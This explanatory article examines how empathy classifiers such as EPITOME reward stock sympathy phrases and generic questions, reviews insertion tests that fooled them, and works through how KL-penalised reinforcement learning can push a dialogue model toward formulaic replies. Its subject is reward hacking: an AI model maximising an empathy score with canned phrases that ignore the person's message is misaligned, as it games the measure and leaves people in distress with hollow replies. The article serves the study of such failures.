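# Formulaic sympathy phrases as a shortcut to high scores from empathy classifiers

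## How is empathy scored by machine, and how does the score train a model?

An empathy classifier is a program that reads a written reply, usually together with the message it answers, and rates the level of empathy in the reply. Researchers use these ratings to compare dialogue systems, to select training examples, and as a direct training signal. However, sympathetic wording is easy to produce without any attention to the other person. A stock phrase such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" or a generic question such as "What happened?" fits almost any unhappy message, yet either can raise the score. Evidence that classifiers reward such phrases would not show that training against a classifier fills a system's replies with them, and neither finding would show that people dislike the result.

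Someone might write, "My landlord is selling the flat and I have six weeks to find somewhere that will take my dog." One possible reply is "I'm so sorry to hear that. That must be terrible. What happened?" Another is "Six weeks is no time at all, and you must dread every listing that says no pets. Are you afraid you'll have to give the dog up?" The first reply would also fit a bereavement or a failed exam, and it asks for something the writer has just explained. The second makes sense only as an answer to this message. Which reply an empathy classifier would rate higher depends on what its makers told their annotators to count.

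### The EPITOME scale

Much of the research relies on EPITOME, a framework, dataset and classifier built for online peer support, where untrained volunteers answer posts by people in distress. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. EPITOME rates three mechanisms of empathy in a reply, each as 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The paper illustrates these levels with possible answers to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

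- An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" only alludes to such a feeling and gets a 1, while "I feel really sad for you" names it and gets a 2.
- An interpretation conveys an understanding of what the other person feels or is going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak. "This must be terrifying" is strong, because it specifies the feeling, and an account of a similar experience of one's own is strong too.
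- An exploration asks about something the post left unsaid. "What happened?" is generic and therefore weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

The three levels add up to a total between 0 and 6. A reply that only gives advice or facts gets 0 on all three. The classifier's average total was 1.09 across 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, a peer-support network.

We can use these rules to score the two replies about the flat by hand. "I'm so sorry to hear that" scores 2 because it names a feeling, and Sharma and colleagues mark "I'm sorry" as a strong emotional reaction in one of their examples. "That must be terrible" also scores 2 because it is their example of a strong interpretation. "What happened?" adds 1, so the stock reply scores 5 out of 6. The specific reply gets 2 for recognising the dread and 2 for a question that names a fear, but it scores only 4 in total because the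 replier expresses no feeling of their own.

The scheme does not penalise specific writing, since the second reply would score 6 with "I'm so sorry" in front. But the stock reply loses only one point for ignoring the message. Exploration is the only one of the three mechanisms for which the annotators had to choose directly between "generic" and "specific". For emotional reactions, they judged whether the reply made the feeling explicit, which a stock phrase does.

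### The labels and the classifier

A classifier has to learn these rules from labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues collected 10,143 pairs of a support-seeking post and a reply, 7,062 from TalkLife and 3,081 from mental-health forums on Reddit. They trained eight freelance annotators by phone and with feedback on practice posts. The annotators read each reply alongside the post it answered, chose a level for each mechanism and highlighted the words that justified it. On shared posts, pairs of annotators reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that a single annotator rated each response, so most of the labels rest on one person's judgement.

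The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model that turns text into numerical representations. One copy encodes the post and the other encodes the reply. An attention layer then mixes information from the post into the representation of the reply, and a final layer outputs 0, 1 or 2. Each of the three mechanisms has its own trained version of the classifier. On held-out Reddit pairs, the classifiers matched the annotator's level in 79% of cases for emotional reactions, 84% for interpretations and 93% for explorations. The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because about 84% of the Reddit replies contain no exploration, and a program that always answered "none" would be right in about 84% of cases.

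The classifier can underrate or overrate stock phrases. It sometimes missed a short "Sorry to hear that!" in a reply that otherwise consisted of instructions, and it mistook some phrases like "You are not alone" for strong interpretations. So scoring a reply by hand helps predict the classifier's output but doesn't guarantee it.

Sharma, Miner and colleagues released only the Reddit pairs in *Empathy in Text-based Mental Health Support*, the code repository that accompanies the paper. Anyone who wants the TalkLife pairs must ask the company. By default, the released code reads at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, so only the opening of a long reply affects its score. Researchers elsewhere mostly train on the Reddit pairs, so the full label counts for those pairs in the original paper are useful.

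| Mechanism | None | Weak | Strong | Weak labels as a share of weak and strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 2,034 | 899 | 148 | 86% |
| Interpretations | 1,645 | 115 | 1,321 | 8% |
| Explorations | 2,600 | 104 | 377 | 22% |

*Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) swaps the original rows for interpretations and explorations, apart from differences of a few pairs. It lists 2,604 replies with no interpretation, 104 with a weak one and 376 with a strong one; for explorations, it lists 1,626, 114 and 1,344. An independent tally in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) agrees with the original paper that 84.4% of replies have no exploration, 3.4% a weak one and 12.2% a strong one. The error matters here because the swapped rows would make only 8% of questions weak.

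Weak explorations are less common in the Reddit data than on TalkLife. Annotators found an exploration in 481 Reddit replies and labeled 104 of them (22%) weak, compared with 767 of 1,925 (40%) on TalkLife. A classifier trained on the public Reddit data therefore gets only about a hundred examples of generic questions, and most of the questions that count as explorations are labeled "strong". The middle level is even rarer for interpretations. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, retrained the classifier on the Reddit data and found that its interpretation part did not predict "weak" for any of 617 test items, so in practice that scale had only two values, 0 and 2.

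### Metric, filter and reward

The score is most often used as an evaluation metric. Researchers have a new system answer a set of messages, run the classifier over the answers and report the average score. *RE-LLM* (2026), which presents a model that responds to speech, does this with the released EPITOME classifier for emotional reactions and explorations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the EPITOME framework as a common way to measure expressed empathy.

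The average is based on the empathy a reply expresses, which, as Sharma and colleagues point out, may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives. They coded expression because asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and carries ethical risks. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the classifier's output as a learned proxy for the annotators' labels, not as a measure of perceived empathy. The score also depends heavily on the scoring model. Ha, Lee and colleagues scored the same 200 replies by the model Llama 3.1 8B with the EPITOME classifier and with GPT-5-mini, which had the original annotation instructions. The mean level for interpretations was 0.46 with the classifier and 1.88 with GPT-5-mini.

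A score can also be used to filter the conversations a model will learn from. In *CoMAE*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the Reddit pairs, after merging "weak" and "strong" into "yes" because the classes were so unbalanced. They applied the classifiers to a much larger collection of Reddit conversations and removed every conversation whose last reply showed none of the three mechanisms, about 40% of the total. Under that rule, one recognisable phrase in the last reply is enough to keep a conversation, and "What happened?" counts as much as a question about the dog. *Efficient-Empathy* (2024) uses ChatGPT instead of an EPITOME classifier to score each dialogue for "sensibility" and "rationality", and a threshold determines which dialogues remain.

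The score's third use is as a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. In a sense, people were the first to learn from this score. Sharma and colleagues gave three computer science students low-scoring replies with automatic feedback on what was missing, and the average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0 after the students rewrote them. The sample feedback in the paper recommends ready-made sentences, including "This must be terrible" and "I am feeling sorry for you".

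### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model human replies and raises the probability of each word the human chose. Reinforcement learning uses scores for the model's own replies. The model being trained, called the policy, reads a message and writes a reply one token at a time. A scorer then gives the finished reply a single number, the reward. If the reward is above the training algorithm's estimate, an update makes the reply's tokens more probable in similar contexts, and if it is below, less probable. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards wording that scores well. The reward does not record whether a sentence suited the message or merely sounded kind.

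Ma and colleagues, for example, started from T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations that crowdworkers wrote around emotional situations. They trained three EPITOME-style classifiers on the Reddit pairs. Then they ran 1,600 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

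Their reward compares the levels of the generated reply with those of the human reply to the same message. It equals exp(−L), where L is the total mismatch (the cross-entropy) over the three mechanisms. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for a bad mismatch, so asking a question adds nothing to it if the human asked none. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a more direct design that rewards every increase in the 0-to-6 total. Other scorers can replace the classifier. The reward in *RLVER* (2025) is the final emotion score of a simulated user, and *Echo-N1* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs of better and worse replies.

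A policy trained only on the empathy reward can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The trainers keep a frozen copy of the starting model. For each token of the reply, they divide the policy's probability by the frozen copy's, take the logarithm, multiply it by a coefficient β and subtract the result from the reward. Ma and colleagues set β to 0.2. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 where the starting model gave it 0.3, the ratio is 3, its logarithm is about 1.1 and the deduction is 0.22, which is large when the empathy reward cannot exceed 1.

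They also tried training without the penalty. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model (lower usually means more fluent), rose from 12.90 to 14.49. They took the second figure after only 600 steps because perplexity kept rising with further training. The penalty thus protects fluency, but it has no term for whether the reply suits the message.

### What can go wrong with a reward

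Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. There is some evidence that the EPITOME score originally tracked something of value. On TalkLife, people seeking support were 79% more likely to start following a volunteer after a reply with a total score of at least 1 than after a reply with a score of 0. But those volunteers wrote phrases like "that must be terrible" because they had read the post and thought so, not to satisfy a classifier. The correlation may not hold for replies that include such phrases because they score well.

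Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. In an example from the 2021 paper by Sharma and colleagues, a system that turns every response into "That must have been really hard for you" might seem to have solved the task, but its replies would have no connection to what each person had written. The researchers therefore added another reward term, based on the mutual information between message and reply, to keep replies specific and diverse.

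A form-based reward depends on the wording of a reply and little on whether the reply suits the message. A system trained on it may still write apt replies, but doing so doesn't raise its score. A test for this kind of reward is to pair the same reply with an unrelated message and see whether the score changes. The EPITOME classifier receives the message as input, but *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that it makes little effective use of it.

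## What do empathy classifiers respond to?

Lee and colleagues used two methods to test how much the message affects the EPITOME classifier's rating of a reply. First, they built a much simpler classifier that gets only the reply, and compared its results with EPITOME's on the standard test. Second, they put stock phrases into conversations where they were out of place and recorded the labels the EPITOME classifier assigned.

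### A classifier without the message

The simple classifier consists of micromodels, each of which detects one kind of language by comparing a text with a list of example sentences. Members of the same group had earlier used the method to assess the mental health of social media users. For EPITOME, they built one micromodel for each of its three mechanisms. The procedure has four steps.

1. The examples come from the training data. The passages that EPITOME's annotators highlighted become the lists. "Everything will be ok" is an example for emotional reactions, and "How are you now?" is one for explorations.
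2. A program splits the reply into sentences. Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, encodes each sentence and each example, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Each micromodel computes the cosine similarity between every sentence of the reply and every example on its list. It keeps only the highest value, which is 1 for an identical sentence and near 0 for an unrelated one.
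4. The reply is now just three numbers. An explainable boosting machine, a classifier that adds up a separately learned contribution from each input, converts them into "none", "weak" or "strong".

The score for mechanism c is max cos(r, z), where r ranges over the sentences of the reply and z over the examples for c. The formula doesn't include the message being answered, so "What happened?" gets the same score whether the other person is losing their flat or has just announced a wedding.

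Lee and colleagues trained on a random 75% of the pairs, used 5% for tuning and 20% for testing, and averaged the results of ten runs. For EPITOME, they reused the Reddit figures from the original paper. No official split exists, so those figures come from a different random split, and differences of a point or less are not meaningful. The table below also includes a version of the EPITOME classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained without the message, in one of several experiments that each removed a component. The last column is a baseline that always answers "none".

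| Measure (%) | EPITOME | EPITOME without the message | Micromodels | Always "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions, accuracy | 79.43 | 79.15 | 88.26 | 66.38 |
| Emotional reactions, F1 | 74.46 | 71.47 | 59.52 | 26.60 |
| Interpretations, accuracy | 84.04 | 83.57 | 92.71 | 54.58 |
| Interpretations, F1 | 62.60 | 62.41 | 62.73 | 23.54 |
| Explorations, accuracy | 92.61 | 91.67 | 95.27 | 83.90 |
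| Explorations, F1 | 72.58 | 64.59 | 61.47 | 30.41 |

The micromodels have the highest accuracy on all three mechanisms, but their F1 scores are about 15 points lower than EPITOME's for emotional reactions and 11 points lower for explorations.

Accuracy and F1 can differ because accuracy is the share of all replies classified correctly, whereas the F1 in the table gives a rare level as much weight as a common one. For a single level, precision (P) is the share of replies assigned to that level that belong there, and recall (R) is the share of replies belonging to that level that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The table reports the macro-averaged F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for "none", "weak" and "strong".

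Only 148 of the 3,081 Reddit replies (4.8%) contain a strong emotional reaction. A classifier that got every "none" and every "weak" right but called every strong reaction weak would have an accuracy of 95%. Its F1 scores would be 1 for "none", 0.92 for "weak" and 0 for "strong", which average only 0.64. The micromodels' accuracy of 88.26 and average F1 of 59.52 fit this pattern, but Lee and colleagues don't break the results down by level, so we can only infer that the micromodels miss the strong reactions.

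Jisun reports results by level for the retrained interpretation classifier that never predicted "weak". It was right in 82% of cases, with an F1 of 0.85 for "none", 0.82 for "strong" and zero for "weak". The zero lowers the average F1 to 0.56, even though only 23 of the 617 test replies were "weak".

The micromodels seem good at detecting whether a reply contains an emotional reaction, but poor at judging how strong it is. This is a weakness if the score is to serve as a reward, because a reply scored 2 would be rewarded more than a reply scored 1. The missing message probably isn't the cause, since EPITOME without the message still reaches an F1 of 71.47 on emotional reactions, 12 points above the micromodels. More likely, the micromodels lack a detailed representation of the reply, because they reduce it to three similarities.

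The message might matter only for explorations, where the EPITOME classifier's F1 falls by 8 points without it. Yet F1 falls to almost the same level when Sharma and colleagues leave out the highlighted passages (64.44) or the extra pre-training on TalkLife text (65.26), neither of which has much to do with fitting a reply to its message. The Reddit data contain 104 weak explorations, so a 20% test set has about 21, and classifying a few of them differently would move the average F1 by several points.

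These comparisons show that a classifier can do well on the benchmark without the message, but not whether the EPITOME classifier actually ignores it. Almost every reply in the data comes from a person who had read the message, so replies that don't fit are rare, and a classifier that could recognise them would gain little on this test.

### Three example sentences per mechanism

EPITOME also has a second task, which is to extract the passages that make a reply empathic. For this task a micromodel marks a whole sentence if its similarity to any example exceeds 0.7. Lee and colleagues noticed that only a small part of each list was doing any work. They counted how often each example triggered its micromodel during testing, removed the least used ones step by step, and found that for some mechanisms three examples were enough to match or beat EPITOME. The sentences that remained were these:

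- **Emotional reactions:** "I'm sorry", "I feel you" and "I know how you feel".
- **Interpretations:** "I know how you feel", "I understand how you feel" and "I feel the same way".
- **Explorations:** "What happened?", "Why do you feel like that?" and a bare "Why?"

All nine sentences would fit almost any unhappy message, and "I know how you feel" is on two of the lists. But the result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the researchers chose the sentences by their performance on the test data. They acknowledge this and warn that the result may not hold beyond this dataset.

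Their own baseline provides a second reason. The next table gives the extraction scores by word and by passage. A passage counts as found if it overlaps enough with the one the annotator highlighted.

| Measure (F1, %) | EPITOME | Micromodels, full lists | Always "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions, words | 53.57 | 70.30 | 66.98 |
| Emotional reactions, passages | 64.83 | 69.13 | 66.98 |
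| Interpretations, words | 57.40 | 54.94 | 54.94 |
| Interpretations, passages | 55.90 | 54.08 | 54.94 |
| Explorations, words | 71.56 | 86.92 | 84.53 |
| Explorations, passages | 84.48 | 86.64 | 84.53 |

The paper's abstract highlights a 16.7-point lead over EPITOME, which is for marking the words that express emotional reactions. The baseline, which presumably marks no words, already leads EPITOME by 13.4 points on this task. Its score of 66.98 is close to the share of replies that contain no emotional reaction, so an empty answer seems to get full credit for each of those replies. The micromodels score 3.3 points higher than the baseline on emotional reactions and no higher on interpretations.

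A micromodel with an empty list would also mark nothing, so it would score 66.98 on passages for emotional reactions and 84.53 for explorations, matching or beating EPITOME without any examples. The short lists are therefore poor evidence that three sentences capture what annotators mean by empathy. They do show which examples the replies in the test set most often resembled, and those examples are stock phrases and generic questions.

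### The insertion test

Lee and colleagues tested the EPITOME classifier more directly. They took random conversations from two collections unrelated to emotional support: PersonaChat, which contains small talk between strangers playing assigned characters, and Ubuntu Dialogue, which contains technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. They inserted one of the three sentences for a mechanism into each response, so an explanation of how to reinstall a driver might also include "I feel you." They then ran the classifier on the altered responses.

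| Inserted sentence | PersonaChat, labelled empathic (of 1,000) | Ubuntu, labelled empathic (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three for emotional reactions | 997 | 992 |
| One of the three for explorations | 969 | 994 |
| One of the three for interpretations | 695 | 444 |
| Always "I feel the same way" (interpretations) | 990 | 989 |

For emotional reactions and explorations, inserting one sentence was almost always enough to get a high score. Lee and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the surface form of the response, regardless of context.

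The interpretation results are less uniform. Suppose the three sentences came up equally often, and "I feel the same way" succeeded 99% of the time, as it did when it was used every time. The other two, "I know how you feel" and "I understand how you feel", must then have succeeded in about 55% of the PersonaChat conversations and only 17% of the Ubuntu ones. The sentences were the same in both collections, so something in the surrounding text affected the label. That could equally have been the message or the rest of the response.

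The low rates may also reflect the training labels. EPITOME gives "I understand how you feel" as an example of a weak interpretation, but the training data has hardly any examples of that level, which pushes the classifier towards "none" or "strong". "I feel the same way" is closer to describing a similar experience, which the annotators counted as strong.

Lee and colleagues report no run on the same conversations without the inserted sentence, which is a reason for caution about the whole test. Small talk is full of questions, so some of the 969 PersonaChat responses might have counted as explorations anyway. That explanation is less plausible for emotional reactions in technical support.

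They also assume that the altered responses are not empathic, which no annotators checked. "What happened?" is a sensible question for someone whose computer won't start, and a polite volunteer may well say "I'm sorry." A human annotator who followed the EPITOME rules could have labelled some of these responses as weakly or even strongly empathic. The classifier was trained on mental-health forums, so it may behave differently on Ubuntu questions than on the messages people normally use it for.

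A cleaner test would keep the reply fixed and change only the message. Lee and colleagues suggest examples of this kind for future benchmarks, such as the reply "That's terrible, I'm sorry" to the message "I got promoted!", but they did not run such examples through the classifier.

Still, most of these objections concern whether the label was wrong, and they matter less to someone who wants to use the score as a reward. Adding the same sentence to each response was enough to get a positive label in nearly every conversation, whether or not a careful annotator would have agreed with that label.

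### Later tests of the EPITOME classifier

Jisun came close to the cleaner test in 2026, with the retrained classifier. Three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) answered 40 emotional and 40 neutral prompts, and the classifier scored the answers for emotional reactions. The gap between the two groups, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within the groups), was 3.5 for Llama, 3.1 for Qwen and 4.8 for Gemma. A d of 0.8 already counts as large. Jisun then replaced every prompt with the same placeholder text and scored the same answers again, which gave values of 3.6, 3.1 and 4.5. A second placeholder gave much the same result.

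This result, from a different method and a different university, supports Lee and colleagues. For emotional reactions, the classifier could tell the two groups apart from the replies alone. But this was easy, because answers to a sad message and answers to a factual question differ so much in wording that no scorer would need the message to distinguish them. All of the answers were also written for the prompts they originally accompanied, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would score a warm reply to the wrong message.

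Another of Jisun's experiments tested specificity with 16 hand-written pairs of replies to emotional messages. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and closing, but in between, one named the message writer's particular experience and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. A classifier that measures understanding should score the specific reply higher. The interpretation classifier did so in 11 of the 16 pairs, with an average advantage of 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 2, a result that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

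With only 16 pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest preference for specific replies. It is also unclear how well hand-written pairs like these represent understanding. In a separate check, six volunteers compared eight pairs that Jisun had built to differ in understanding, and picked the intended reply in 21 of 47 judgements, no better than guessing. The result is therefore more a warning that the classifier may not distinguish these replies well than a measurement of how well it does. If the preference is as small as it looks, though, replacing "that must be so hard" with something about the dog does little to raise a system's interpretation score.

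Jisun also checked whether longer replies score higher. Among Gemma's answers, each additional word changed the interpretation score by about −0.003, which was not distinguishable from zero. Padding is therefore not an obvious way to raise the score, as one would expect with a classifier that cuts off its input after 64 tokens.

### Other trained scorers

No one seems to have published a repeat of the insertion test on a different empathy classifier. The nearest equivalent is from a related task and predates the paper by Lee and colleagues. *PAIR* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022) introduced a scorer for counsellors' reflections, which are statements that restate what a client has said or implied. Complex reflections, which add an inference about the client, rank above simple paraphrases, and advice or questions rank lowest. The two papers share one author, Rada Mihalcea, so they are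 not fully independent.

In preliminary experiments the scorer "tended to ignore the client prompt", although it received the prompt and response as a single text. The researchers therefore took good reflections from the training data, attached them to other clients' prompts, and trained the scorer to rank these mismatched pairs below the original ones. They also trained a plain classifier and a plain regression model, each with and without mismatched pairs.

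The test set came in two versions, one with only the original replies and one that also contained replies from other prompts, which counted as the lowest quality. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the scores and the correct quality levels, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Scorer | Mismatched pairs in training | Original replies only | With swapped replies added |
|---|---|---|---|
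| Classifier | No | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Classifier | Yes | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Regression model | No | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Regression model | Yes | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| PAIR | No | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| PAIR | Yes | 0.72 | 0.74 |

When trained without mismatched pairs, all three scorers perform very well on the original replies but much worse when the test includes swapped replies. The training data is the likelier cause, because the scorers had different training objectives but the same kind of data. EPITOME's data has the same gap. Its annotators judged each reply in the context of its post, but a classifier can learn from their labels that context matters only if the same words sometimes get different labels under different posts. This must be uncommon in a forum where people answer what they have read.

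However, every scorer did worse on the original replies after training with mismatched pairs. PAIR gave its highest score to one of the best replies for 93% of prompts before this training and 64% after. Reflections also differ from empathy as EPITOME defines it. Min and colleagues observed that emotional reactions to mental-health posts tend to get low reflection scores. Their experiment is good evidence for how a trained scorer comes to neglect the message, but only indirect evidence about any particular empathy classifier.

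Newer work has mostly not tested this. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* trained models on 18 empathy-related tasks and gave them the previous post wherever a dataset had one, but did not examine whether the models used that post.

*EMPA* (2026) is an exception. It presents a method for scoring conversations with simulated people who have set personas. *EMPA* kept the replies and reversed the constraints in the persona they were meant for. Across 251 pairs, the score fell by 1.22 on average, a larger change than when a language model rated the replies directly. The EPITOME classifier apparently lacks this sensitivity. But all 251 replies had positive scores before the reversal, and if the scores are noisy, a group selected this way will score somewhat lower the second time even when nothing has changed.

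It is unclear whether the most recent trained classifiers detect appropriate emotional understanding or only surface warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained four empathy evaluators on about 45,000 texts from several sources, partly because earlier evaluators each depended on a single dataset. Their best evaluator picked the same reply as human raters in 78% of comparisons. However, each comparison was between two replies to the same question, one written to be more empathic than the other, so an evaluator could do well by recognising warm wording and ignoring the question. Shi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their evaluators do more than this.

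## Why would raising the score favour stock phrases?

Suppose a classifier's score didn't depend on the message at all, the extreme case of what Lee and colleagues' insertion test suggests. The reward for a reply y to a message x should depend on both, r(x, y), but with this classifier it would be just r(y). The reply with the highest r(y) would then score highest for every message. A system that fully maximised this reward would give the same reply to someone with six weeks to find a flat and to someone whose father has just died.

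Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training can collapse onto one text even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. If training only maximises the expected reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the top texts if several tie. For a dialogue system, one best reply per message might be acceptable as long as different messages had different best replies. But if the reward does not depend on the message, the same reply scores highest for every message.

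### Three sentences reach the maximum

Much of the incentive to use stock phrases would remain even if a classifier read every message and applied the EPITOME rules without error, because the score is a sum with a ceiling. The stock reply about the flat scored 5 out of 6, losing a point only because "What happened?" is generic. It would score 6 if it ended instead with "Are you feeling alone right now?", which Sharma and colleagues count as a strong exploration. That question counts as specific because it names a feeling, even though it could be put to almost anyone in distress.

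Beyond that point, showing more understanding does not raise the score. If the replier also mentioned the dog, the deadline and the no-pets listings, the total would still be 6. Rewarding the increase in the score instead of the score itself, as Sharma and colleagues did in 2021, does not change this. The same original score is subtracted from the score of every possible rewrite of a reply, so the rewrites rank in the same order.

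However, the specific reply about the flat also scores 6 if it begins with "I'm so sorry". Since 6 is the maximum, the stock reply only ties with the best specific one. Which of them comes to dominate depends on what the model was likely to write before training.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises the following quantity for each message:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

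Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing reply y, p(y) is the trained model's probability, and β is the penalty's strength. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum.

1. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange term, λ(Σ p(y) − 1).
2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero: r(y) − β(ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.
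3. Rearranging gives ln p(y) = ln p₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every reply.

The trained model's probability of giving reply y is therefore proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a model has only three possible replies to a message. The stock reply has a starting probability of 0.10 and a reward of 6. A specific question with some mild reassurance has a starting probability of 0.30 and a reward of 3, and advice after a brief "I'm sorry" has a starting probability of 0.60 and a reward of 2. To get the new probabilities, we multiply each starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divide each result by the sum of all three.

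| Reply | Weight with β = 1 | Share | Weight with β = 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | 0.10 × e^6 = 40.34 | 79% | 0.10 × e^3 = 2.01 | 40% |
| Specific question | 0.30 × e^3 = 6.03 | 12% | 0.30 × e^1.5 = 1.34 | 27% |
| Advice | 0.60 × e^2 = 4.43 | 9% | 0.60 × e^1 = 1.63 | 33% |
| Sum | 50.80 | 100% | 4.98 | 100% |

With β = 1, the stock reply starts as the least likely of the three and rises to about 80% of replies, while the average reward rises from 2.7 to 5.3. The specific question loses more than half of its share, although it scores higher than the advice. Doubling β to 2 limits the stock reply to about 40%, still four times its starting share. Halving β to 0.5 raises it to 99%.

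The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. Ma and colleagues used a β of 0.2 with a reward that stopped at 1, so one reply could gain on another by a factor of at most e^5, or about 148. On a scale from 0 to 6, the limit is higher even with β = 1, at e^6, or about 403.

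A stock phrase is usually only part of a reply, but the same calculation applies. Suppose "I'm so sorry to hear that" adds 2 points wherever it appears, and the rest of the reply scores the same with or without it. With β = 1, the odds of the phrase appearing rise by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. If it initially appeared in 20% of replies, it would then appear in 65%.

### Why common phrases are cheap to amplify

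GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two replies by dividing one optimal probability by the other. The ratio of the trained probabilities equals the ratio of the starting probabilities times exp(difference in reward/β), so modest differences in reward become large differences in probability. When two replies have the same reward, their ratio does not change, however small β is.

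This determines which replies become most common among those tied at the top of the EPITOME scale. If the starting model writes stock replies that score 6 five times as often as specific replies that score 6, training makes both kinds more common, at the expense of lower-scoring replies, but the ratio remains five to one. Stock replies then fill most of the conversations, even though both kinds earn the same reward. If a model started with more specific replies than stock ones at the top of the scale, the same formula would preserve that ratio instead.

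Favouring a common phrase also incurs a smaller KL penalty than favouring a rare one. If training raises one reply from probability q to α and leaves the proportions among all the other replies unchanged, the divergence is α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − q)]. Raising a reply from 10% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.51. Raising a one-in-a-million reply to 50% gives 6.2. With β = 1, that penalty is larger than the score could offset, since a 6-point gain on half of the replies adds only 3 to the average.

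*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for token sequences that a general-purpose reward model would rate highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the starting model. Using it in 1% of replies would increase the KL divergence from that model by 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A KL penalty is therefore very effective against this sort of nonsense, but much less so against "I'm so sorry to hear that", which the model already writes all the time.

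A policy also has to produce a reply before training can reinforce it. If a stock reply has a probability of 10%, a batch of 16 samples will include it at least once 81% of the time. A one-in-a-million reply will turn up in about one in 62,500 batches. Stock replies have another advantage, which the formula leaves out because it treats every message separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all messages, so an update that favours "I'm so sorry to hear that" after one message probably favours it after thousands of others. A good question about the dog is useful for few other messages.

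### Which kind of Goodhart failure is this?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from its goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Any imperfect classifier will cause some of this. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If the two have equal variance, quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score. The error on stock phrases is also systematic, since the same sentence gets the same points every time.

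Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, notes that "typical" outputs avoid this failure, and "I'm so sorry to hear that" is a very typical sentence. But a set of replies that all score 6 would be far outside the TalkLife data, where the average total was 1.09, even if each sentence were ordinary.

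Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a mechanism that fits better. A measure can already be badly wrong about replies close to those the starting model gives, and optimisation can exploit the error by making those replies more likely. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that replies which exploited a reward model were outliers in that model's internal representation. Detection based on such outliers might well miss a phrase that was common before training.

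The closest match seems to be the variety of causal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching them anything. Training on the empathy score likewise directly increases the use of "that must be terrible", without necessarily improving the understanding that led volunteers to write it.

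A reward model can learn to favour a stock phrase that has no connection to quality. In the *RRM* (2024) experiments, researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of about a tenth of the preferred responses in a training set. The phrase had more effect on the scores of a standard reward model trained on this data than on those of a model trained to resist such artefacts.

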